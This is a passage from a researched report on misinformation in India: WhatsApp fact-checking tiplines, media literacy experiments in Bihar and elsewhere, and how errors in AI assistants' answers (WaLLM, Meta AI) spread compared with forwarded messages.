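Corrections may also reduce support for violence. In an experiment by Badrinathan, Chauchard and Niloufer Siddiqui, summarised by Political Science Now, people in India and Pakistan who saw corrections of rumours found the rumours less credible and were less supportive of vigilante attacks in response to them. This held for many kinds of rumour. The result is encouraging because similar messages preceded the lynchings, but the experiment measured opinions in a survey, which may not predict how a crowd that has already gathered would act.

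### From submission to reply

A tipline lets users check a message without objecting to it in front of the group. When a user forwards a message, software first compares it with claims that fact-checkers have already assessed. In an example from Shahi and Hale, a user asks whether alkaline foods help against COVID-19 and immediately gets an existing fact-check back. If there is no match, the message waits for a fact-checker, who consults sources such as government portals, academics and doctors, rates the claim and publishes the result. The tipline then sends the result to the user. Fact-checkers who can't find enough evidence may mark the message "inconclusive" or "out of scope".

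The matching has to cope with many versions of the same rumour. A language model turns each message into a list of numbers, called a vector, in such a way that messages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software then measures how closely two vectors, *a* and *b*, point in the same direction:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (length of *a* × length of *b*).

In *Tiplines to Combat Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms*, Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues (2021) analysed messages sent to a tipline during India's 2019 national election. The Indian organisation PROTO and the journalism project Pop-Up Newsroom set up the tipline with technical help from WhatsApp. The researchers used software that represents each message as a vector and groups messages whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, where 1 means they point in the same direction. An Indian journalist checked three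 messages from each of the 559 larger groups, and in 98 per cent of the groups all three made the same claim. The largest election rumour told voters whose names were missing from the electoral roll to demand a "challenge vote". It arrived 2,121 times, in 213 wordings and five languages, so one fact-check could in principle have answered all of those messages.

### What the 2019 tipline found

Kazemi and colleagues compared the tipline with what was circulating in public WhatsApp groups. Among items posted more than 100 times in those groups, 67 per cent of images and 23 per cent of texts also reached the tipline. Published fact-checks matched only 12 of 119 popular texts. About 80 per cent of the most-shared tenth of images reached the tipline before they appeared in the public groups, compared with about half of images overall.

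This is good evidence that fact-checkers can use tiplines to learn what people see in encrypted chats, at least during a well-advertised election project. The tipline received about a tenth as many messages as the public groups produced, and most of its images did not appear in those groups. Some of them may have come from the private chats that researchers find hardest to reach.

Kazemi and colleagues also counted how often people shared an item in public groups after someone had sent it to the tipline. These later shares made up 38.9 per cent of the total for images and 32 per cent for texts. The researchers say these shares could have been prevented if phones could recognise a debunked item and warn the user. They propose storing fingerprints of debunked images on the phone, so that the check would not break encryption.

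Those percentages are upper limits because they are measured from when a user submits an item, not from when a fact-checker finishes checking it. *Tiplines to uncover misinformation on encrypted platforms*, the published version of the study, adds the condition that fact-checkers must choose the right items and respond quickly.

### How long a reply took in 2021

Shahi and Hale measured how quickly fact-checkers responded to claims sent to tiplines during the spring 2021 elections in four states and one union territory, a federally administered region. Six fact-checking organisations in the Ekta consortium each ran a tipline. The researchers analysed 580 text messages in English, Hindi and Telugu from 451 users. On average, a fact-check was published about three days after the claim arrived, and around 94 per cent of claims took no more than four days. The fact-checkers were under unusual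 pressure because the second wave of COVID-19 was at its height.

A reply after three days is too late for most images, which disappear from public groups within two days. It can still be in time for rumours that return, like the shortened Karachi video. The average covers only messages that fact-checkers had dealt with, so it leaves out anyone who never got an answer.

Nearly two thirds of the messages, 384 of 580, received no verdict. Fact-checkers rated 105 as false, 33 as partly false and 58 as true. The messages without a verdict included reminders, complaints about hospital negligence and questions such as "what is the capital of India". One user asked what to do about a bank that refused to accept coins. These messages distract fact-checkers, and Shahi and Hale suggest explaining a tipline's purpose better or expanding it to offer general news. They also suggest that some users wanted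 somebody to answer their questions. AI assistants can do that at any hour, though their answers may be wrong.

### Whether the replies change beliefs

Researchers know much less about how tiplines affect people's beliefs. *Tiplines to uncover misinformation on encrypted platforms* leaves the effect of the replies to future research. The closest evidence Shahid and colleagues cite is a study in Zimbabwe, which found that credible messages from trusted organisations' WhatsApp accounts increased knowledge about COVID-19 and reduced potentially harmful behaviour. But those organisations sent messages without being asked, whereas a tipline replies only to people who write to it.

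People who write to a tipline already have doubts. The woman in Vijayawada who couldn't imagine her friend sending her anything false would have had no reason to ask. A reply is most useful to someone who is undecided or needs proof to show others. Many of the 2019 users wanted an answer enough to follow up when none came. A tipline could also suit people who now forward a doubtful message to their friends to see whether anyone objects.

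The reply goes only to the person who asked. The family group sees it only if that person posts it there, which is as awkward for them as for anyone else who contradicts an older relative.

Tiplines have also reached a tiny part of the public. The 2019 tipline received about 88,000 text messages, so at most about one in 4,500 of the 400 million Indians on WhatsApp at the time sent one. Reach is a particular concern in villages, where many people are new to the internet. Seelam, Paul Choudhury and colleagues studied reach in villages in *Fact-checks are for the Top 0.1%* (2024). According to Shahi and Hale, the study found that fact-checking organisations rely on WhatsApp tiplines and bots to reach rural users because the app is simple and almost everyone has it.

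### Tiplines for AI-generated media, and an AI bot

In 2024 Meta and the Misinformation Combat Alliance, a group of Indian fact-checking organisations, opened a helpline for deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or pictures made with AI). According to Meta's *MCA’s WhatsApp Helpline* (2024), users forward a suspicious audio note or video to a WhatsApp chatbot, which works in English, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu. A new Deepfakes Analysis Unit assesses the recording with help from fact-checkers and digital laboratories, and replies with its verdict. The announcement sets out the plan but gives no figures for users, response times or accuracy.

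Knowing whether AI made a video is useful, but it doesn't show whether the message is true. The Syrian photographs and the shortened Karachi video behind the kidnapping rumours were both real. A helpline that reported only "no sign of AI" would be correct in both cases, but a frightened parent could take the answer as confirmation of the rumour. Meta says the unit will also debunk false claims, which would prevent this misunderstanding if the reply explains where the footage comes from.

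The Quint, whose fact-checkers already run a tipline, has also built an AI chatbot with Meedan, the non-profit whose software supported the 2019 tipline. Users can ask it questions in Hindi or English on WhatsApp or Telegram, with as many follow-ups as they like. It answers from about 200 of the site's recent stories and supplies links. If it finds nothing, it alerts the journalists. The Quint describes the bot as early-stage and opened it to subscribers first, so it has not been aimed at people new to the internet. The announcement includes no test of whether the answers are correct or whether users believe them.

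The bot can't yet process images and videos, which carry many rumours, but users can still send those to The Quint's older tipline. The bot's archive is also small, and a collection of recent stories would probably not cover old rumours that resurface. But because the bot answers only from articles by The Quint's own journalists, it has less opportunity to make things up than a general assistant, and the newsroom can trace its mistakes more easily.

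## Teaching people to recognise false claims

A tipline helps only people who already suspect a message. Media literacy training teaches people to judge sources and check claims themselves, so they know when to be suspicious. Researchers in India and other poorer countries have tested training that lasted from a few minutes to several months. The short lessons mostly did little for people with limited schooling or internet experience, but a four-month course for teenagers in Bihar clearly improved their judgement.

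### Tips and short videos

In April 2017 Facebook put tips for spotting false news, such as being sceptical of shocking headlines, at the top of users' feeds in 14 countries. WhatsApp printed a version in Indian newspapers the following year. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 study in which Guess and colleagues tested six such tips during India's 2019 election. They surveyed 3,273 Hindi speakers online and 3,744 voters face to face in a largely rural part of Uttar Pradesh. In each survey they gave the tips to a random part of the sample, then asked everyone to judge six true and six false headlines.

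The online participants became slightly better at telling true headlines from false ones. The share who rated false headlines as accurate fell from 49 to 44 per cent, and the share for true headlines fell from 63 to 60 per cent, so the gap widened from 14 to 16 percentage points. When the researchers surveyed people again some weeks later, they could no longer detect any effect. In Uttar Pradesh, where interviewers read the questions aloud, people believed about 62 per cent of the false headlines and 72 per cent of the true ones, and the tips had no detectable effect on either figure.

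Three quarters of the online participants were graduates and 90 per cent used WhatsApp. Among the voters interviewed in person, 6 per cent were graduates and 11 per cent used WhatsApp. The voters who used WhatsApp seemed to benefit from the tips about as much as the online participants, but there were too few of them to be sure. The difference in discernment between the two samples could also be due to chance, so the study is weaker evidence that tips fail in villages than it first appears. Even online, only 28 per cent of those who received the tips could correctly answer all the questions about them.

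Ali and Qazi (2021) tested a short video about misinformation on people with few digital skills in Pakistani cities. The video alone had no significant effect. When interviewers also gave participants feedback based on how they had dealt with false news in the past, their ability to identify it improved by 0.14 standard deviations. Participants, especially women, may also have become more doubtful of true news, but this effect was not statistically significant.

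### Games that teach the tricks

Some researchers have borrowed the idea of inoculation from vaccination, showing people weakened examples of manipulation so that they recognise the real thing later. In the best-known inoculation game, Bad News, players spread misinformation themselves, gaining followers by setting up fake accounts, inventing conspiracies and provoking outrage. More than a million people have played it.

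In *Gamified Inoculation Against Misinformation in India*, Harjani, Basol and colleagues (2023) tested a game of this kind in a randomised trial. According to Amar and colleagues, the game was adapted for offline use and had no detectable effect.

An experiment with the original game seemed to contradict this. Iyengar, Gupta and Priya (2023) asked 1,002 adults recruited from Indian universities to judge headlines before and after playing Bad News. Participants did better afterwards, by 0.45 standard deviations in a later re-analysis. But they all saw one set of headlines before the game and another set after it, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, ran a similar study with 150 Indians recruited online and swapped the order of the two sets for half of them.

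They also used a measure that separates discernment from general doubt. Each participant rated the reliability of two true and six false headlines from 1 to 7, which makes twelve pairs of one true and one false headline. The measure, called the area under the curve, is the share of those pairs in which the participant rated the true headline higher, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect judgement gives 1. Someone who becomes more suspicious and lowers every rating by one point keeps the same score.

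The average was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after. This suggests that Bad News does little for Indian players, but it doesn't fully explain the earlier result. Participants who saw the headlines in the original order did not improve either, so headline order alone cannot explain the difference between the studies. The newer study was also much smaller. It could reliably detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations but not one of 0.1, and more than half of its participants had postgraduate degrees, so they are a poor guide to first-time internet users. Neither study had a comparison group that didn't play.

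Seabrooke and colleagues suggest several reasons why the game might fail. It teaches players about false news but hardly at all about true news. Some of the tricks it teaches, such as polarising language, also appear in reputable newspapers. And people may learn to tell true from false better by practising on examples with feedback than by memorising rules. The Pakistani result fits this last idea, because feedback made the video work. But when other researchers added feedback exercises to Bad News, the gain was only 0.06 standard deviations.

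### An hour of training at home

In March 2019 a woman in Arrah, a town in Bihar, told the political scientist Sumitra Badrinathan how she felt when news from distant cities appeared on her first smartphone: "I feel like God is directly communicating with me". A list of tips for spotting false claims is unlikely to be enough for someone who trusts a phone that much.

*Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* (Badrinathan, 2020) tested a longer lesson in the Bihar city of Gaya in May 2019, during the general election. Interviewers visited people at home for 45 to 60 minutes, which included an opening survey. They demonstrated how to search the web for an image's original source and how to use the website of the fact-checker Alt News. Then they explained why four viral political stories were false and left a flyer with six tips. The debunked stories favoured the BJP in one group and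 hurt it in another, while a third group heard about plastic pollution instead. About two weeks later, after people had voted but before anyone knew the result, interviewers returned and asked 1,224 participants to judge 12 false stories and two true ones.

The training had no detectable effect on average. Participants had understood it at the time, since fewer than 5 per cent still believed either of two debunked stories when asked at the end of the visit. But they either forgot the lesson or didn't apply it to new stories.

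The test left them little room to improve. Fewer than a tenth of participants believed half of the false stories, and the average participant correctly rejected 9.91 of the 12. The study could also have missed a small effect. For two groups of unequal size, the rule of thumb used earlier becomes

smallest detectable effect in SD ≈ 2.8 × √(1 ÷ *n*₁ + 1 ÷ *n*₂).

With 818 people trained and 406 not, the smallest effect the study could reliably detect was about 0.17 standard deviations. It could easily have missed an effect as large as the 0.14 found in Pakistan.

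The average also combined opposite reactions to the false stories that favoured the BJP. After training, people who did not support the party identified 0.277 more of these stories on average, while BJP supporters identified 0.135 fewer. Badrinathan attributes this to motivated reasoning, the tendency to accept evidence that suits one's loyalties and resist evidence that doesn't. For stories that hurt the BJP, the training's effect did not differ significantly between the two groups.

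This backfire is small, and experiments in the United States have rarely found one. It is still a reason not to teach people to spot falsehoods by debunking their own party's stories in the middle of an election. Badrinathan lists other reasons for the poor average result: the political subject, the two-week gap, and the many canvassers who had already visited the same homes. She cautions against concluding that this kind of training can't work.

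Her study also excluded the least experienced users, because participants had to have their own phone, WhatsApp and at least six months of internet access. Only 20 per cent of the households her team approached had anyone who qualified. In the untrained group, people with more digital skills were worse at recognising false stories, which is consistent with Banaji and colleagues' argument that skill offers little protection against prejudice.

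### Weekly fact-checks on a phone

Naman Garg and Monika Yadav tested short, repeated lessons in an experiment that Garg describes in *Learning to Detect Fake News*. They recruited 1,301 people in Uttar Pradesh through Facebook advertisements and, from August to October 2021, sent some of them nine weekly digests of fact-checks through an app they had built. The idea was that false stories follow patterns, so people who see enough debunked examples will start to recognise new ones. Two digests also included longer explanations of birth rates and "love jihad", which are the subjects of many anti-Muslim rumours.

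Garg and Yadav then tested participants on true headlines and on false stories that the digests had not covered. Those who had received the digests were 11 percentage points less likely to believe a false story and 4 points less likely to believe a true one, a gain in discernment of 7 points. Surveys about every three weeks showed that people became more sceptical of everything almost at once, but their ability to tell true from false did not improve until the final survey, so an experiment lasting only a few weeks would have found only the scepticism.

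Whether the trade was worthwhile depends on how many false claims people meet. If *f* is the share of claims that are false, the change in correct judgements is

change in percentage points = 11 × *f* − 4 × (1 − *f*).

The result is positive only if more than about 27 per cent of the claims are false. In Liu and colleagues' sample from the same state, 20 per cent of the most-forwarded items were misinformation, which would give a loss of one point. The share is much lower among all WhatsApp messages, so the loss would be larger. But this calculation treats all mistakes equally. A parent who believes a kidnapping rumour may do far more damage than one who doubts a true report about the monsoon, so a little excess doubt can be a reasonable trade-off.

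The digests also changed opinions. Participants who received them were 13 points more likely to know that the gap in birth rates between Hindus and Muslims was narrowing, and 4 points less likely to support laws aimed at Muslim birth rates and interfaith marriage. They also gave more of their survey earnings to a charity that helps interfaith couples. Because donating cost them money, it is better evidence of a change of mind than a questionnaire answer. The digests affected the kind of prejudice that critics say media literacy training cannot change.

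### Four months of classes in Bihar

The largest experiment took place in rural Bihar, India's poorest state, between November 2023 and March 2024. Amar and colleagues worked with Jeevika, a state government agency for rural livelihoods, whose staff visited households with children in grades 8 to 12 and offered a free government course with a certificate. The researchers waited until 13,592 teenagers from 583 villages had signed up and answered a first survey, then randomly assigned about half the villages to classes on misinformation and the rest to classes in conversational English. Both groups therefore received similar attention, the same certificate and the same reasons to attend.

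Each course consisted of four 90-minute sessions over about 14 weeks, with homework in between. The misinformation course first covered what misinformation is and the harm it does, then media bias and pupils' own biases. In the third session, pupils learned to assess sources and decide what to share. The fourth covered vaccines and how to deal with relatives who spread false claims. Pupils acted out a family dinner in which a child has to respond tactfully to a parent's false claim. The teachers did not recommend particular newspapers or channels, since mainstream outlets also carry false stories. They taught pupils to notice emotional language, not to trust a claim just because it came from their own community, and to take health questions to people such as ASHAs. All the examples concerned health, and the course avoided politics because the government was a partner.

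Pupils attended about three of the four sessions on average, and 53 per cent attended all four. In the weeks after the course, interviewers asked them to judge four true and four false health claims, only two of which had come up in class. Pupils from the villages with the misinformation course were 0.32 standard deviations better at telling true from false than those who had studied English. This figure counts everyone assigned to the course, including those who skipped classes. Belief fell for all four false claims, most for the claim that cow urine cures COVID-19 (0.44 standard deviations) and least for the claim that mobile phone towers cause cancer (0.18). The course also improved pupils' judgement of what to share and which sources to trust, and reduced their reliance on traditional remedies for serious illness, each by 0.21 standard deviations.

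About four months later, after the 2024 general election, the researchers telephoned a random sample of 2,059 of the pupils and a parent or guardian of each. They asked about health again, and also about political stories that had gone viral during the campaign.

| Who answered, and when | Subject | Discernment (SD) | Rejecting false claims (SD) | Accepting true claims (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
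| Pupils, within weeks | Health | 0.32 | 0.18 to 0.44, by claim | slight fall |
| Pupils, about four months later | Health | 0.26 | 0.33 | −0.06 |
| Pupils, about four months later | Politics | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| Parents, about four months later | Health | 0.27 | 0.28 | −0.01 |

None of the numbered falls in the last column is statistically significant. Unlike the readers of Garg and Yadav's digests, the pupils did not clearly lose belief in true claims, although a small loss is possible. Nearly everyone already believed the true claims at the first survey, for example that smoking causes lung cancer, so these claims were a weak test of whether the course made pupils too suspicious of less familiar facts.

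The political result is the most surprising, because no teacher had mentioned politics. It suggests that pupils learned a habit of checking rather than a list of myths. The parents' result is harder to interpret. They had attended no classes, yet they improved as much as their children at that point. Amar and colleagues think homework and handouts brought the lessons home. Parents and children answered from the same household, so some parents may also have heard their child discuss the questions. The researchers found no reliable improvement among parents beyond health claims.

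The course did not make pupils more likely to act against misinformation on average. Interviewers asked pupils to choose between a serious newspaper and an entertainment magazine in a lottery for a subscription, and invited them to volunteer as a "truth ambassador" to help dispel rumours in the community. Pupils who took the course hardly differed from those who did not, though most pupils already chose the more responsible options, which left little room for an increase. Boys who took the course became more willing to act and girls did not, but this difference was statistically significant only in pupils' own accounts of how they would behave, not on the two tests. Pupils became less inclined to pass on a friend's false message but no more inclined to correct the friend. People in WhatsApp groups also commonly leave false messages uncorrected.

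### Had all earlier training failed?

Some earlier media literacy experiments in the Global South, meaning the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America, had positive results, so the course tested by Amar and colleagues does not follow a record of uniform failure. They write that every earlier experiment there produced a null result, but some of their own footnotes contradict this. They credit the written tips of 2019 with a gain of 0.11 standard deviations among online Indians, and a four-minute video in Côte d'Ivoire with gains of 0.12 to 0.15. They also mention a six-week course in Nigeria with positive results, though they doubt its design. The Pakistani video with feedback also had a significant effect.

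Garg and Yadav's experiment is the strongest counter-example, since it took place in India, lasted ten weeks and tested people on unfamiliar stories. Its digests of fact-checks gave people answers rather than teaching them a method, but readers still became better at judging stories the digests had never covered, which is what training is supposed to achieve. In South Africa, Bowles, Croke and colleagues encouraged people to follow regular fact-checks for six months (*Sustaining Exposure to Fact-Checks*). Amar and colleagues consider the effects of that experiment closer to their own results than to those of the short lessons.

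Before the Bihar course, no large randomised experiment had tested a sustained programme of classes, and single in-person lessons for Indians with little schooling had produced no detectable gains.

### Why the course may have worked

Dose is the explanation Amar and colleagues favour. The experiments differ greatly in length, and the table arranges them from shortest to longest.

| Training | Length | Main result | Reported by |
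|---|---|---|---|
| Written tips, online Indians | minutes | small gain, gone weeks later | Guess and colleagues |
| Written tips, mostly rural Uttar Pradesh | minutes | none detected | Guess and colleagues |
| Video, urban Pakistan | three minutes | none detected | Ali |
| The same video with personal feedback | a little longer | 0.14 SD | Ali |
| Bad News game, online Indians | at least 7.5 minutes | none detected | Seabrooke and colleagues |
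| Home visit, Gaya | up to an hour | none on average | Badrinathan |
| Weekly digests, Uttar Pradesh | ten weeks | 7 points | Garg |
| Classes, rural Bihar | six hours over 14 weeks | 0.32 SD | Amar and colleagues |

The two longest programmes did best. Repetition might matter because discernment took weeks to appear in Garg and Yadav's surveys. Pupils in Bihar who attended only one session showed no gain, and most outcomes improved only among those who attended three. But keen pupils attend more classes, so the extra sessions may not have caused the improvement. Programme length also doesn't explain why a few minutes of teaching with feedback worked in Pakistan while a home visit in Gaya did not, unless the visit had a modest effect that the study was too small to detect.

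Badrinathan, who worked on both Bihar experiments, stresses the government's authority. She told Stanford Social Innovation Review that official backing made parents want to send their children and made pupils take the classes seriously. In the researchers' survey, more than 95 per cent of parents said they would enrol their children again, and over a quarter of these mentioned their trust in Jeevika. But the English classes had the same backing, so authority alone cannot have produced the difference between the two groups, though it could have made the lessons on misinformation more persuasive. Garg and Yadav, however, got results with an app and no teacher.

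Part of the effect might come from livelier teaching. A media literacy organisation chose 50 teachers, including journalists, professors and fact-checkers, from 400 applicants for the misinformation course and trained them for two days. A different recruiter found the English teachers. Still, better English lessons would probably not have taught pupils that cow urine does not cure COVID-19.

Age may have helped too, because teenagers are used to learning from teachers and may have weaker party loyalties than adults. Amar and colleagues found no sign that pupils from BJP families responded differently from other pupils, unlike the adult BJP supporters in Badrinathan's study. But their partnership with the government meant that Amar and colleagues could not ask families about politics. They estimated each household's party from what local leaders told them about how its caste group voted, and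 such a rough estimate could easily hide a real difference. The gains among parents, and among the adults who read Garg and Yadav's digests, suggest that older people can learn as well.

Health was probably an easier subject than politics. Among the pupils who studied English, 55 per cent believed that exorcism can cure snake bites, and a teacher could correct that belief without attacking anybody's party. The adults in Gaya already rejected most of the false stories, and their lesson came in the last weeks of a bitter election campaign. These different starting points may explain as much of the gap between the two results as the difference in teaching time. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a review of experiments with 194,438 people in 40 countries, found that people rate true news as far more accurate than false news when asked to judge it. It concludes that most people lack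 motivation, not skill. That conclusion fits the Gaya result quite well, but it fits the pupils less well, because many of them had apparently never learned that exorcism does not cure snake bites.

Pupils took the classes after school in 100 fairly new community libraries, not in village schools as Stanford Social Innovation Review reports. Amar and colleagues chose the libraries partly because absenteeism is high in Bihar's public schools, where a 2022 survey found only half of enrolled children present on the days surveyors visited. They put the cost at 4.84 dollars per pupil, or under a dollar if existing public school teachers taught the course and start-up costs were excluded. Nobody has tested the cheaper version, and overworked teachers might not achieve the same results.

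School lessons about health claims generally improve pupils' knowledge and skills in the short term, according to a review cited in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association. The Bihar pupils' gains lasted at least four months. Badrinathan and her colleagues are planning a study in Brazilian public schools that compares two ways of teaching the subject, which may help distinguish between the explanations. John Marshall, a political scientist at Columbia University who worked on the South African study, sees two further obstacles. Politicians who benefit from misinformation may not want schools to teach pupils to spot it, and someone still has to find a way to reach adults who have left school.

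### Pupils without phones

Only 11.5 per cent of the Bihar pupils owned a mobile phone, and 19 per cent used the internet. Most of them therefore learned to look for the "forwarded many times" label and to trace old photographs without a way to practise on their own messages. The experiment shows that teenagers can learn to judge claims that an interviewer reads to them, but not what they would do with a video from a relative when nobody has asked them whether it is true.

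The outcomes were survey answers, including the choice of a newspaper and the offer to become a truth ambassador. The researchers wanted to check whether more pupils got vaccinated but could not get the records. Pupils who had spent four months hearing about the dangers of misinformation may also have guessed which answers the interviewers hoped for. Guessing this would not have helped them tell which unfamiliar claims were true, so it probably explains little of the gain in discernment, but it could explain more of the change in what they said they would share.

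Only some of the lessons would also help people who ask an AI assistant for advice. An assistant's answer has no forwarding label and rarely uses the emotional language that pupils learned to distrust. But asking an ASHA (a community health worker) about a doubtful remedy works just as well whether it came from a relative or an assistant.

The course may be most valuable as preparation, because pupils took it before most of them had a phone or a habit of forwarding messages. Many will have got phones since, but the last published survey took place about four months after the classes ended, too early to show whether pupils judge messages better than their neighbours once they are online.

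## How an assistant's answer reaches people, compared with a forward

The Bihar pupils learned to judge messages that other people had already passed on. An AI assistant's answer reaches the user directly, without a chain of senders, and usually no group sees it. Unlike WhatsApp with a forward, the company that runs the assistant can read the exchange and change what the next person gets.

### From question to answer

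Suppose a woman hears that a home remedy cures dengue fever and asks Meta AI whether this is true. Her phone sends the question to Meta's servers, where a language model writes the answer a few letters or words at a time. The model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. At each step it calculates how likely each continuation is and picks one of the likelier ones, partly at random, so a neighbour who asks the same question a minute later may get different wording. The answer appears in the woman's own chat with the assistant, and Meta can store it along with the question.

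Encryption doesn't stop an assistant's operator from seeing a conversation, because the assistant is one of its two ends. *WaLLM* (Eltigani, Faisal and colleagues, 2025) describes a general-purpose research chatbot of the same name, built on WhatsApp with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Messages were encrypted in transit, but the researchers recorded every one, along with its time and any button the user had pressed. They could also tell whether users with read receipts switched on had read a reply. By contrast, researchers who study forwards in private groups depend on people to donate their chats.

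The WaLLM team also replaced the underlying model as newer or cheaper ones came out, and users couldn't see which model or instructions had produced their answers. Unless the model runs entirely on the user's device, an operator can change the answer for everyone who asks from then on, whereas a video that has reached a thousand groups stays as it is.

| | Forward | Assistant's answer |
|---|---|---|
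| What sets it off | Someone sends it, usually unasked | The user asks a question |
| Content | The same copy in every chat | Composed anew each time |
| Who sees it | The whole group | Normally the user alone |
| Who could object | Any member of the group | Only the user |
| Who can read it | People in the chat | The user and the provider |
| How a correction arrives | Someone has to post it in each group | The provider changes the model or its instructions |

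An assistant's false answer reaches only people who ask, while a false forward reaches people who never wondered about its subject. But people who ask may be about to act on the answer.

A group doesn't see an assistant's answer, but this is a smaller loss than it seems because group members seldom object to false forwards. Losing the conversation afterwards may matter more. Villagers discuss forwarded messages in person because several of them have seen the same one, but they won't know what an assistant told a woman about her pregnancy unless she brings it up.

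### A million people ask the same question

The number of people an assistant misleads depends on how its errors are distributed. Let *q* be the probability that an answer to one particular question is false. If *N* people ask it, the expected number of false answers is

false answers = *N* × *q*.

Suppose a million people ask about the dengue remedy and believe the answer. If the model errs independently each time with *q* = 0.05, it misleads about 50,000 of them, and the number almost certainly falls between 49,000 and 51,000. If its training text repeated the false claim so often that the model produces it nearly every time, with *q* = 0.99, it misleads about 990,000.

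An accuracy test may not show which case applies. One model could have a *q* of 0.05 on every question. Another could have a *q* of 0.99 on one question in twenty and be right on all the others. Both would score about 95 per cent on a test that asked each question once. Testers can tell them apart by asking each question many times, and users can do a crude version of the same check.

| | *q* = 0.05 | *q* = 0.99 |
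|---|---|---|
| False answers among a million | 50,000 | 990,000 |
| Chance of getting two false answers in two separate chats | 0.25% | 98% |
| Chance that a misled user's neighbour gets the right answer | 95% | 1% |

Asking again or comparing notes with a neighbour exposes most random errors. It makes systematic errors look better confirmed.

Liu and colleagues estimate that a piece of misinformation reached about 770 groups. Those groups had about 62,000 memberships in total, many held by the same people, and hundreds of users had to forward the message to reach them. A systematic error in an assistant's answers to a popular question could mislead far more people without anyone forwarding it.

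The provider can also end a systematic error with one update. Suppose the million questions arrive at 20,000 a day for 50 days, and the provider corrects the answer after five days. The error will have misled about 99,000 people by then, and the remaining 900,000 questions will get the right answer. The model that errs at random misleads 50,000 people over the 50 days if nobody improves it. In this example, the systematic error misleads fewer people only if the provider fixes it within about two and a half days.

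Questions about a rumour probably don't arrive evenly, though. If they die down as quickly as sharing of most images in public WhatsApp groups, most people will have asked before the provider acts. An update also doesn't correct the wrong answers people have already received. The provider may have a record of who asked and could write to them, but it is unclear whether a company would admit an error to 99,000 people.

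Central control can also spread errors. A badly tested update can introduce a new one for every user on the same day.

The million identical questions are a simplification, because people word their questions differently, ask in different languages and refer to things they said earlier, any of which can change *q*. In WaLLM's records, about 22 per cent of typed questions made sense only with additional context, such as one about a good multivitamin "in my case".

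### What people asked WaLLM

Eltigani and colleagues recruited users of WaLLM, a general assistant inside WhatsApp, through personal contacts in Pakistan and Sudan and among African diaspora communities in the United States. They analysed 96 users over the first 11 months. All were adults who spoke English, and the service handled only text, so the study offers little evidence about people who read with difficulty. It is still one of the few public records of what people ask such an assistant.

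Health and well-being was the largest subject, at 28 per cent of typed questions in a sample of about 360. One user asked why their gums ached, and others wanted meal plans or help checking medical information. General knowledge came second at 17 per cent, but those questions became less common after the early months, while health questions continued. Health made up 6.7 per cent in a worldwide study of ChatGPT that the researchers cite, though the two studies may define the category differently.

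About 12 per cent of the sample asked WaLLM to verify something, for example whether "they" can put mRNA vaccines in vegetables. People send this sort of question to tiplines, but WaLLM answered it without a fact-checker.

The researchers judged about 9 per cent of the answers, some 30 in all, unacceptable. Most of these concerned current news, product details, online content or local matters. Users gave no sign of doubt about nearly two thirds of the unacceptable answers, and most of these unquestioned errors came well after users had got to know the service. The error rate is out of date because the models were much weaker than today's, but users may still behave the same way.

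Users reacted to the other third of the errors by correcting WaLLM, rephrasing the question or requesting a new answer. People in the Jharkhand groups objected to false forwards far less often. Part of the gap comes from counting a rephrased question as doubt, and the sample is tiny. But users also don't risk a family quarrel when they contradict a chatbot.

Use was very uneven and faded quickly. Seventeen people tried WaLLM once and never came back. Eight people, each with more than a hundred sessions, wrote 83 per cent of the typed questions. People asked 64 per cent of the questions in the first three months, compared with the 27 per cent expected if use had been steady over the 11 months.

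WhatsApp's design contributed to this, because the app lists recent conversations first and a chatbot that sends no messages moves down the list. For about two months, the researchers therefore sent everyone a daily message with a question another user had asked and a button for the answer. About twice as many people used the service on those days. Of 47 repeat users they examined, 33 had their last session while the messages were still going out. The effect of the messages is uncertain, because the researchers did not choose the message days at random and the novelty was wearing off anyway.

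The daily message made WaLLM a little more like a forward, because it arrived unasked and showed everyone the same question. In the 24 hours after each message, people began 56 per cent of sessions by tapping a button rather than typing, compared with 16 per cent at other times. People who tap a suggested question all ask the same thing, so a systematic error in its answer would mislead most of them. A language model picked the questions by ten criteria, such as whether they were funny or of general interest, but none of the criteria concerned whether WaLLM could answer them correctly.

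### Where the two paths meet

When a user pastes an assistant's answer into a WhatsApp group, it becomes an ordinary message under their own name, and the provider's next update won't change it. Suppose 1 per cent of the people with a false answer about the dengue remedy paste it into a group of 33 members, the average in the Jharkhand village. The random error then reaches 500 groups, while the systematic error reaches 9,900 groups with about 327,000 memberships in total. Members who receive the same claim from two relatives, in different words, may take it for independent confirmation even though both copies came from one model.

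People can also bring Meta AI into a group chat by typing "@Meta AI", and everyone in the group sees the answer. Members can dispute it without accusing a relative of lying.

AI-generated pictures and videos are easier to count than text pasted from an assistant. In *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, Garimella examined more than 2,000 viral items from over 1,000 WhatsApp groups in rural India, collected between August and October 2023. He found fewer than a dozen AI-generated items, or under 0.6 per cent. Most were images or videos, including pictures of futuristic buildings passed off as current Indian projects. He found no AI-written text, but nobody can reliably recognise a paragraph copied from an assistant, so the true figure for text is unknown.

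The share was still low during the 2024 general election. Garimella put it at "maybe 1%" of the content his team had seen, according to WebJosh's *'Cheapfakes', not deepfakes, spread election lies in India*. Cheapfakes are real recordings that someone has cut, slowed down or given a false caption. Most of what people flagged to the Deepfakes Analysis Unit's helpline also involved simple editing, the unit's head, Pamposh Raina, said in the same story, as published in BusinessWorld. In her own account of the election, Raina (2024) describes few deepfake videos but more synthetic audio.

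These figures are too old to describe what Indians forward today. Image and video generators have become much better since, and companies have given Indian users free subscriptions to them. In its review of 2025, the fact-checker Alt News described a year in which AI transformed disinformation. One example was a picture of the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi with a woman, which an X user captioned as showing a couple. Alt News showed that it was fake by generating a very similar image from the old photograph of the woman used to make it. But the review collects examples, mostly from public platforms, and doesn't measure how common such pictures are on WhatsApp.

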